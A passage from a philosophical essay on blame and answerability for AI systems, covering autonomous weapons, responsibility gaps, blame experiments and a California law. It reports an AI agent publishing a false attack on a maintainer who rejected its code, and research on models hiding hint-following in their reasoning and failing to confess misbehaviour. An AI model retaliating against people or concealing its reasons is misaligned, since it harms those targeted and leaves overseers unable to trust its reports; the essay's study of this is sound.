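The first claim is the opposite of what Altehenger and colleagues conclude, and Tollon gives less argument for it than they give for theirs. Saying that the values really belong to the designers raises the history objection again. The third claim is more damaging to the robot taxi argument. If Tesber cannot represent that the man has interests, it cannot have weighed them and found them unimportant, which is what Travis did.

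The second claim looks less plausible now. Later in 2022, Cicero produced a sensible justification for attacking Russia, and language models now generate long justifications for their actions. It is still unclear whether these justifications have anything to do with why they acted. Tollon does consider the philosopher Daniel Tigard's idea of letting machines provide simpler answers, such as why Netflix recommended a particular show. But he warns that companies could use satisfying answers to hide ethical problems in their products.

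Tollon's conclusion therefore depends on which capacities a machine has, and he limits much of it to AI that existed when he wrote.

### What blaming a machine can achieve

Even if a machine doesn't deserve blame, there may be some point in blaming it. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) examine what blame does for people and how much of that it would still do when directed at a machine. Showing that such blame is useful would not show that the machine deserves it.

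Retribution doesn't justify blaming a machine, because its purpose is to make the guilty suffer, and a machine without feelings probably can't suffer from blame. Altehenger and Menges also doubt that there is anything good about making the guilty suffer. Even so, *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that conditions are ripe for the public to demand formal punishment of AI, despite researchers' warnings that it would be misplaced.

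Blame could still change the machine's behaviour if the machine can learn from it. A supervisor might read people's complaints and reprogram it, or it might learn from the complaints directly. Altehenger and Menges think this could work better than it does with humans, because a well-designed machine would not be weak-willed or start blaming others. That is optimistic, given how little KataGo gained from training against the ring attack. In any case, a complaint that leads to reprogramming works like a report of a faulty brake, which nobody would call blame.

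The results are mixed for moral conversation. When people blame a friend for a cruel joke, they give her a chance to explain herself, apologise and see how the joke looked to them. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the AI systems of the time could take part in such a conversation, including ChatGPT, because it could not explain how it reached its decisions. But people also become better at recognising moral reasons by talking about the crimes of slaveholders and Nazis who are long dead, and they could talk about Tesber for the same purpose.

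Protest and signalling are the functions of blame that apply most easily to machines, because neither requires the target to understand anything. Pedestrians who protest insist that their safety matters, whether or not the taxi can hear them. People also use blame to show others which values they hold and whose side they are on. In one example, a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else. Diners who object show the other customers that they won't tolerate racism.

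Altehenger and Menges add another function of blame, taken from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. We can blame someone by changing our relationship with her after she has damaged it. An employer whose butler draws up careless staff plans may give the job to someone else, and the users of a program that neglects the same task may stop relying on it and order a new one. Responding to the program this way makes sense, but it is hard to distinguish from the managing attitude that Tollon recommends, since people also stop relying on a kettle that leaks.

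*Till I can get my satisfaction* quotes the philosopher Trystan Goetze's objection that "blame without a responsible subject is merely shouting into the void". Altehenger and Menges can answer that bystanders will hear the shouting. But if the purpose is to reach bystanders, pedestrians could achieve just as much by protesting against the taxi company, which can also change its cars. The comparison with slaveholders doesn't help answer Goetze, because slaveholders, though they can no longer hear us, were responsible people when they did wrong.

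Blaming the machine could also distract attention from its makers. Altehenger and Menges accept this and say that the usefulness of blame is only one reason to blame, and that other reasons can outweigh it. They add that sometimes no human is at fault, and sometimes the human at fault is not there when a victim needs support. That may justify the diners in the restaurant in speaking up at once. They could tell the customer that the way the robot treated him is outrageous without supposing that the robot deserved their anger.

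Blaming people who don't deserve it is usually unfair because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges argue that this objection does not apply to a machine that cannot be hurt. But harmless blame can still be mistaken. In their paper with Schulte, they compare blaming something that is not blameworthy to being amused by a joke that isn't funny. If a crowd gathered around Tesber and called it a murderer, that might comfort the dead man's family, but the accusation would still be false if Tesber could not understand that it had killed anyone.

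## The commander who follows an unexplained recommendation

If Tesber cannot answer for running a man over, the man's family will want to know who can. The taxi company is an obvious candidate, because it deployed a car whose main goal was profit. It is harder to say who should answer when someone follows a machine's advice in good faith and the result is bad. Simpson discusses such a case in his chapter on Move 37, where he asks what a military commander should do if a computer recommends a plan that looks as wrong to her as AlphaGo's move looked to Fan Hui.

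### A tank in the wrong place

In a military headquarters, staff officers gather information about the enemy and draw up possible plans, and the commander picks one and gives the orders. Simpson expects AI to do much of the planning. This sounds less alarming than a weapon that attacks without human approval, because the commander can always reject a plan. A human is said to be "in the loop" if the system needs her approval before it attacks, and "off the loop" if it doesn't need her at all.

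His example is a plan to send a tank into a town where an army would normally send soldiers on foot. Tanks are vulnerable to infantry in narrow streets, so the plan looks reckless. But the system may have calculated that the town has almost no enemy infantry. It may also have found that only a tank could get through fast enough to drive the enemy from positions on the far side that threaten a vital bridge. The commander sees the recommendation but not these estimates. If she rejects it, she can defend her decision with rules that every officer learns, but she may lose the bridge.

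The person who placed AlphaGo's stones never faced this choice, because the job was to copy the move on the screen. No lives depended on those moves, either. An unusual military plan generally makes some soldiers safer and puts others in more danger, and those in more danger may never find out. Nobody can know beforehand whether the plan is safer overall, and Simpson adds that nobody can know afterwards, because the army never tries the alternative.

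The commander would have trained with the system and have some idea of how reliable it was. Simpson accepts this, but replies that training never includes the real enemy, who will keep changing tactics. KataGo repeatedly lost to an attacker trained specifically against it, which supports his point. An enemy army would have good reason to look for similar weaknesses in a planning system.

### Whether the commander is to blame

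Simpson begins his argument about blame by imagining an automatic gun on a ship that has to hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. She is in the loop, but she has no time to check any of the targets. If one turned out to be a rescue helicopter, it would be unfair to blame her. He warns that armed forces might find such an arrangement useful, because it gives them an individual to blame instead of the institution.

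Simpson thinks the commander is in a similar position, although she has more time. The plan conflicts with the principles she would normally use to judge plans, so she can't assess it on its merits. She can only consider how reliable the system is in general, and establishing that was mainly the job of the people who developed, tested and approved it. He concludes that if she uses the system as they instructed, she is not to blame when a plan fails. Responsibility shifts to the officials and institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use.

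He extends this to recommendations that any officer might have made, and to praise as well as blame. Armies have long celebrated commanders such as Napoleon and Nelson for their instinctive understanding of battle. He expects that if a machine makes the plans, there will be a "post-heroic era of warfare" in which only soldiers at the lowest levels can be heroes.

Simpson holds that some person or institution is always responsible, but that sometimes nobody is to blame because those responsible did nothing wrong. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier and kills him, the decision to authorise the weapon may still have been justified, provided the expected good outweighed the risk to innocent people. Simpson requires that the weapon endanger civilians less than an army without it would, and as little as the technology allows. He also holds that an army may not make its own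 soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger.

The comparison with the gun operator is the weakest part of the argument. The operator has five seconds, in which she can only hold the button or let go. The commander may have an hour, in which her staff could work out that the tank plan makes sense only if the town is nearly empty, and send a drone to check. If the drone finds soldiers with anti-tank weapons at the upstairs windows and she sends the tank anyway, the system's recommendation is a poor defence. And if she already favoured the plan for bad reasons of her own, it is hard to see why the system's recommendation should clear her of blame.

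Simpson also considers an objection from medicine. Some bioethicists worry about AI diagnoses that are more accurate than a doctor's but that nobody can explain, because patients should share in decisions about their treatment. He replies that a patient may prefer a worse treatment that she understands, since she takes the risk herself, but a commander may not accept more deaths among her soldiers just so that she can explain her plan. If the army knows that the system's recommendations lead to better results, he says, she has a duty to follow them. But he has argued that training can't settle how the system will do against a real enemy. If the army doesn't know whether the recommendations lead to better results, she has no such duty and must use her own judgement.

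### The responsibility gap

The idea that nobody may be responsible for what a machine does goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for a machine. Matthias argued that this becomes unfair when machines learn, because manufacturers and operators can no longer predict, even in principle, how the machines will behave. Society can either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that our ordinary ideas of responsibility leave nobody answerable for some harms.

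In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself could be responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. He argued that the programmers don't control what a truly autonomous weapon decides, and may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong target. The officer doesn't choose its targets. The weapon can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow thought a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

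Like Hussain's argument about Move 37, these arguments overstate how much foresight responsibility requires. An army that uses a system it knows to be unpredictable can foresee that the system may kill the wrong people, even if the army can't predict whom. A responsibility gap is more plausible if everyone took proper care and nobody expected that kind of harm.

### Volunteering to answer

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and asks whether people can close them just by saying so. Words can change what people owe one another, as when a patient's consent permits a surgeon to cut her open. Kiener argues that people can similarly make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system has caused.

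Kiener rejects a more demanding proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, who think a commander can and must accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm her autonomous weapons cause. On Kiener's proposal, she takes on only the duty to answer, and she can take it on before or after the harm.

This is the more plausible proposal, since a mother who offers to go to prison in her son's place does not become guilty of his burglary. Taking on a duty to answer is more like a new headteacher promising to answer to parents for an accident that happened before she arrived. She can find out what went wrong, explain it and apologise on the school's behalf, but she can't offer her predecessor's reasons as her own. Similarly, a commander who volunteers to answer gives a bereaved family someone to question, but volunteering doesn't tell the commander why the system selected the tank.

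### Answerable without being at fault

Two years later, Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* that there is usually no gap, because plenty of people are already answerable. He proposes that someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. He calls this strict moral answerability.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over and kills a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to an answer from the driver. He might have to say only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Even if the parents already know this, they can ask to hear it from him. Showing that he took care would clear him of blame, but he would still have a duty to speak to them.

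Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach and fails to, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had a reason to protect pedestrians and, despite all his care, one died. If he walked away saying it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect for the child and the parents. Answering the parents' questions is part of the next best thing he can do.

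Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects no judgement of the driver's. He never took anything to be a reason for hitting a child, and he has no cause to drive differently in future. Part of this disagreement is about what the driver is answering for. He can't justify the child's death, but he can justify how he drove, which does reflect his judgement. He also owes the parents more than kindness, since a passenger in the lorry could be just as kind and the parents would not have the same claim on the passenger. Kiener's view explains why the driver in particular has to answer to them.

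The view also makes it harder for a machine to be answerable. A self-driving lorry that caused a child's death would be answerable under this condition only if it had obligations, and a machine that can't understand obligations has none.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener then applies his condition to a self-driving car. Carol designed software that speeds the car up when the road ahead looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither Carol nor Dan was careless. But both helped to cause the crash and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. In a real case, the testers, regulators, safety consultants and dashboard designers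 might be answerable too.

Involving more people also doesn't leave each of them with less to answer for. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that we should not cut responsibility up "like a pie". On this view, a person either is answerable or isn't, though someone who contributed less may have a weaker duty to answer.

So many people contributed that we can't in practice hold them all answerable, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener thinks volunteers can help. If Carol comes forward, she gives the victims permission to direct their questions to her, so they do her no injustice by singling her out. This also strengthens his earlier proposal, because Carol was already answerable before she came forward, so volunteering doesn't have to create responsibility out of nothing.

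The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. Kiener himself says that it may be appropriate to start with the people who bear more responsibility, which is not an arbitrary choice. Plane crash investigators also manage to question many people, from the crew to the makers of small parts, although nobody could do this for every minor mishap. In the commander's case, Simpson's argument suggests starting with the officials who approved the system. The commander should be next, since she gave the order.

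### What the commander can say

Suppose the commander follows the recommendation, hidden infantry destroy the tank, and the mother of one of its crew asks the commander why she sent it there. The commander can't describe the system's calculation. In Sandis's terms, the calculation is a reason why the tank went into the town, but it isn't a reason for which she sent it. Her reasons might be that the system's plans had beaten those of experienced officers in most exercises, that its testers had approved it for fighting in towns, and that her drone had detected nobody.

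Those could be good reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were not simply guessing, because they had seen it help similar patients. Kiener also points out that being answerable doesn't require a detailed technical explanation.

But the commander's reasons justify relying on the system more than they justify the plan. If the mother asks why it had to be a tank, the commander can only say that the system is usually right. The commander's evidence for the system is also weaker than the doctor's evidence for a headache drug, because an enemy might study the system to find out when it fails.

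She also needs to know what the system is designed to maximise. If it maximised only the chance of taking the bridge, as AlphaGo maximised only its chance of winning, it might recommend sacrificing fifty soldiers to raise that chance by one percentage point. The commander can learn the system's goal without understanding its calculations. If she never asked, she can't assure the mother that anyone gave weight to her son's life.

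The officials who approved the system would have to give the rest of the answer, including how they tested it and why they gave it that goal. Together they might justify both adopting the system and trusting it that day. If the recommendation came from a flaw like KataGo's, perhaps none of them could say what was supposed to be good about this plan, and they would still owe it to the mother to admit that.

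### Whom people blame

Experiments on how people divide blame show whom they are likely to ask for an answer, but can't show who deserves the blame.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

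Participants thought it wrong for Jarvis to use the fertiliser knowingly. What Jarvis knew affected their judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot, which made little difference. They were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the man did, even when they could say instead that it merely "had information".

The exception was that participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when people actually fell ill. They also blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which is the reverse of how we usually treat humans. This last difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), so it needs repeating. Stuart and Kneer suspect that real harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. Their experiment couldn't confirm this, because participants were asked only about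 Jarvis, not about the farm or whoever built the robot.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies with people in Britain and the United States, one with 50 participants and the others with about 160 each. In every version of their story, someone steals money by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each of several parties caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The table gives the average blame rating in five versions.

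| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek power, and hacks banks to pay for it | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells a human to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks a human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

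The AI got more blame than a user who asked only for money, but less than a human who made the same choice to hack. That fits the earlier finding about the robot. An AI that chose its own goal got no more blame than one that chose only the means.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the loss, and their ratings of the user fell while those of the AI hardly changed. In the last study, the AI consisted of a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, this split reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Participants seem to have treated blame rather like Zimmerman's pie, though nobody had told them to divide a fixed amount.

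The commander reads a plan and approves it, which none of these users did. If people judged her in a similar way, they might blame her less for the tank than if she had thought of the plan herself, and less again once somebody mentioned the manufacturer. That would support Simpson's claim as a prediction, but it wouldn't show that the commander deserved less blame, because naming other parties doesn't change what she knew or could have checked.

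### Blaming the machine in court

A company may try to use this tendency to its advantage. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) discusses the case and reports no example of such a defence succeeding.

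California has since barred defendants in civil lawsuits from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. It comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025 and which has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

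The law leaves other defences available, so a defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was at fault. The technology industry group TechNet had objected that the bill would make companies liable for any harm connected with AI, however careful they had been. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had pointed out that people who sue must still prove their case, and the Senate added explicit protection for other defences in September 2025.

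The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without testing it properly near roadworks. A car reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have to show that the company's design or testing was at fault. If she did, the company could not avoid liability by arguing that the car had decided to accelerate.

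JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* connects the law with a principle from IBM's 1979 training materials, that a computer can never be held accountable. But the law doesn't depend on that principle. An employer can be liable for what an employee does even though the employee is a responsible adult. Similarly, a company in California could not escape a lawsuit by proving that its AI system was a moral agent.

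The law also doesn't guarantee that someone will pay. A company that tested its software thoroughly might still argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Courts will have to decide when that argument becomes the forbidden one, since both may rest on the same evidence that the software did something unexpected. If the company won, the pedestrian might get no compensation, though on Kiener's view the company's engineers would still owe her an answer.

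## The software agent that attacked a maintainer and apologised

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking a volunteer programmer who had turned down its work. Soon afterwards it published an apology. At first, nobody else came forward to answer for the article. Unlike the people who played Diplomacy against Cicero, the programmer had not agreed to take part in a game.

### The rejected contribution

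The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to it by opening a "pull request", which a maintainer then reviews. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI tools had brought a surge of poor proposals. The project had therefore begun to require a human to take responsibility for any new code and show that they understood it.

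The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work from someone's computer for days with little supervision. On 10 February it proposed replacing one command in matplotlib with a faster equivalent. The opening of its request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cites tests in which the new command took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, or 27.67 instead of 36.47, depending on the data.

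Shambaugh had run those tests himself. In a second post, he says he had found the improvement and written it up as an exercise for beginners to learn from, which took him longer than making the change would have. He thought this effort was wasted on "ephemeral AI agents", and he closed the request.

The agent replied with a link to an article on its own website accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison 2026). It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It claimed that its code had threatened him and put his decision down to "insecurity, plain and simple". In a second article it listed the lessons it had drawn, one of which was to fight back. It then apologised in the pull request discussion and in a separate post.

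The agent's work had few technical faults, though the maintainers later decided that the gain in speed depended too much on the particular machine to be worth having. But its article wronged Shambaugh by publicly naming him and making false claims about his character to get him to change his mind. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link to the agent's website rather than his.

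### The person running the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, The Decoder reported. In an account that Shambaugh quotes in a later post, the operator described telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and set its own reminders to check for replies. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

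The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", which is presumably missing a "not". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

Nobody outside can check this, because the only public record of the agent's activity is what it posted. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote the posts while pretending to be an AI at 5%. In favour of the agent having acted alone, he points out that the request, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of unbroken activity, and that the research and writing happened too fast for a person. Against it, the operator is anonymous and waited six days to speak up. If the operator did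 direct the attack, the agent's apology is of little interest here, because the agent would have been apologising on the operator's behalf.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down or let humans bully it when it was right. The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down was added, so the agent may have written it. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training, and one of its few rules is "Don't be an asshole."

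On Kiener's view, the operator would owe Shambaugh an answer even if they had taken every precaution, which they hadn't. Not having told the agent to attack would be a weak excuse, like that of someone who lets a dog off the lead beside a playground and says he never told it to bite. The operator offered an apology that Shambaugh called half-hearted, but never explained why the agent was still running six days after the article appeared.

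### What an apology requires

Suppose a junior architect emails the whole office to say that her boss rejected her design because he is jealous of her. To apologise properly, she would have to admit that she wronged him, tell him truthfully why she did it, and promise not to do it again. A language model can easily write an admission, an explanation and a promise, but whether it has apologised depends on whether the admission and promise are sincere and the explanation is true.

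The agent's post, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, is a fairly good admission of fault. The agent wrote that it had "crossed a line" and had responded "in a way that was personal and unfair". It accepted that maintainers have good reasons for limiting who contributes, such as the work of reviewing code, and that it should have asked for clarification. The operator may have prompted the post with a remark about professionalism, but didn't tell the agent what had been unprofessional, so the agent seems to have worked that out from its critics or for itself.

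The admission was also incomplete, because the agent did not name Shambaugh or withdraw any particular claim about him, and the original article stayed online. If the architect told her boss she had been unfair but left a copy of her email on the noticeboard, he would wonder how sorry she was. The agent had published the article without help, so it could presumably have made amends by taking it down or correcting it. This counts against an argument made by a commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, that language models can't be responsible partly because they can't make amends.

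The agent's promise to keep its responses "focused on the work, not the people" is more of a problem, because of how such an agent remembers. The underlying model does not change as people use it. When a new session starts, the software gives the model some stored text to read, and anything missing from that text is lost. The agent's SOUL.md file contained the line "Each session, you wake up fresh," followed by a statement that its files were its memory. The promise could therefore bind the agent in later sessions only if it was in a file that the model would read then. The agent may have saved it somewhere, but the SOUL.md that the operator published days later did not contain it, and still included an instruction not to stand down.

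Relying on files for memory doesn't by itself make an agent unable to promise. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories might write in a notebook that he shouted at his neighbour and has promised not to do it again. If he reads the note each morning and takes it seriously, he can keep the promise.

Rathbun's case is stranger than his because the operator switched between several models from different companies, so the model that apologised may not have been the one that wrote the attack. This is more like a hospital ward where the night nurse reads in the log that the day shift promised to phone a patient's daughter. The promise belongs to the ward, and the night nurse keeps it because she understands why a worried daughter should get the call. Rathbun's promise would work that way only if each new model treated the note as a reason to hold back when somebody rejected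 its code.

Shambaugh knows of no further attacks, and the agent went on proposing changes to other projects until its account became inactive later that month. We can't learn much from so short a period. A test in Fleig-Goldstein's spirit would have been to reject its code again, more rudely.

### Whether a model's account gives its real reasons

The agent never told Shambaugh why it had attacked him. It promised to read projects' policies in future, suggesting that it hadn't known the rules, but its article had already complained that AI agents were not welcome. Not having read a policy is also a poor explanation for calling him insecure. In a later post, the agent published its configuration file, SOUL.md, and commented, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Several experiments bear on whether anyone should have believed the agent if it had blamed the line about not standing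 down.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably made the difference, so a faithful account of its reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. When the hint was information that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

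The team also trained models by rewarding them for following planted hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the task they mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Sometimes they wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

However, a model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas researching a man's career takes many written steps. A full log of Rathbun's working might therefore have been better evidence of its reasons than the apology, but the public has no such log.

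A simpler case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer's rough size, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but its own way of adding had developed separately during training.

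The model need not have been lying. Rathbun's apology could similarly have come from the many apologies people have written. Its headings, on what happened, what the agent learned and what it would do next, are ones programmers often use in reports on software failures.

Models' reports about themselves do sometimes connect to what happens inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

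Another of Lindsey's tests bears more directly on apologies. He put a word that didn't belong, such as "bread", into the model's own reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model tended to call the word an accident. But if he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. So the model seems to have been able to check a reply against what it had been about to say. An agent that starts a new session without a record of the old one can't make even this check, so it has to read its article as a stranger would.

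OpenAI has tried to train models to admit when they misbehave. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it could reduce the reward for the answer. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

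The 4.4% is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it left more than one misdeed in five unreported. The method also resembles giving a witness immunity, which is a good way to find out what happened but doesn't show that the witness is sorry. And a model's report that it broke an instruction can be accurate even if the model can't identify the cause.

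Newer models still misdescribe their own work at times, as peralice's tentative tests of Claude Fable 5.2 suggest.

People also explain their choices with reasons that were not their real ones, which psychologists call confabulation. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied it could have mattered. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. They noticed at most about a quarter of the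 swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made.

If giving a false explanation in good faith disqualified an agent, nobody would be answerable. But when people explain themselves, others can also challenge their reasons and hold them to those reasons. Suppose the architect tells her boss that she wrote the email because he had humiliated her in a meeting. A colleague can point out that she drafted it the day before, and she would have to reconsider. If her explanation survives, her boss can hold her to it. He might agree to criticise her work in private, and she would then have no excuse for writing another such email after a private talk. Even a reason that played no part in the original act can change what she does later.

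Rathbun could have had the first part of that conversation, because within a session a language model can take in an objection and revise what it has said. The second part requires something to carry over from one session to the next. For Rathbun, that was a set of files that the operator, the agent or a change of model could alter at any time.

### Answering in a limited sense

Some philosophers think machines can be answerable without meeting all these demands. In "Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem" (2021), Daniel Tigard recommends designing some devices to recognise when people demand answers and to respond. He hopes this would keep people in touch with a world full of technology they don't understand. Rathbun already had this ability, since it could tell its operator which code it had fixed and it replied to its critics.

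*Should Care Robots Answer?* (Kropf, 2026) makes a similar case for robots that look after patients. Kropf divides answerability into a subjective side, the actor's own reasons and justifications, and an objective side, how understandable and morally sound the explanation is. He argues that we can treat care robots as answerable but not as accountable in the human sense, and that the people they affect may be entitled to demand explanations from them. In a related article, announced in the University of Graz's *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026), he and two colleagues describe such robots as suitable targets of "thin blame" but do not regard them as moral agents.

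If a robot brings a patient her painkillers an hour late, she shouldn't have to write to the manufacturer to find out why. The robot might tell her that a man down the corridor had fallen, and that would be a real answer. But her right to that answer may be a claim against the hospital and the maker, like her right to a readable label on the bottle. If she objects that she was in agony and the man only needed help getting up, somebody has to consider whether she is right, and a robot that can only repeat its explanation leaves that to the staff.

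On the objective side, Rathbun's apology was easy to understand and mostly sound. Its weakness is sincerity, which Kropf concedes current systems can approximate only "in a minimal sense". This hardly matters in the painkiller case, where the nurses can check whether a man fell, but it matters a great deal for an apology, because nobody can check a change of heart that way.

### Whether a model can own what it wrote

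In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be even partly responsible, because responsibility belongs only to agents that can commit themselves. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, not just to the people who interpret them. It must also be able to take its actions as its own and to acknowledge or repudiate them later. Keshet thinks language models meet neither condition.

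Much of Keshet's argument concerns how models produce text. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Keshet says that this randomness doesn't make anyone an author, though it may look like choosing. He gives the example of a model that produces a firm defence of keeping promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no means of reconciling the two.

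He is right that randomness isn't authorship, but randomness doesn't rule authorship out. If the architect couldn't decide between two openings for her email and tossed a coin, the email would still be hers. As Keshet mentions, software can also be set to pick the most likely word every time, and nobody would think a model became more or less responsible when an engineer changed that setting.

So Keshet's argument depends on his claim that models only reproduce statistical patterns and never respond to reasons. He supports it by describing training in which a model learns to predict the next word of human text and never produces text of its own. That leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for text it has produced itself. Such training doesn't show that a model grasps reasons, but it does mean that next-word prediction doesn't fully explain how the model came to act as it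 does. Keshet replies to functionalists that playing the right causal role doesn't make a state meaningful to the system. If he is right, no change in a model's behaviour could be evidence against his view, and the dispute is again the one about borrowed beliefs that Searle's followers had with Dennett over Deep Blue.

His requirement that an agent be able to repudiate its actions is more useful, because we can look for evidence of it. Rathbun told itself to fight back and then wrote that escalating had been wrong, which reads as a repudiation. Lindsey's test with the word "bread" also suggests that a model can sometimes tell its own words from words someone else has inserted into its output. But Rathbun left the article up, and a later session might have defended it just as fluently. We normally say someone has repudiated an accusation only if they have stopped making it.

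### Whether answering is an ability at all

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that it is a mistake to look for answerability inside the machine, as the experimenters and Keshet do. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which people keep track of one another's commitments. If I tell you the shop is open, you may rely on it, ask how I know, and trust me less if you find it shut. On this view, being answerable is a position people hold in such a practice, where others can challenge and sanction them, and no test of a model's abilities could show that it holds one.

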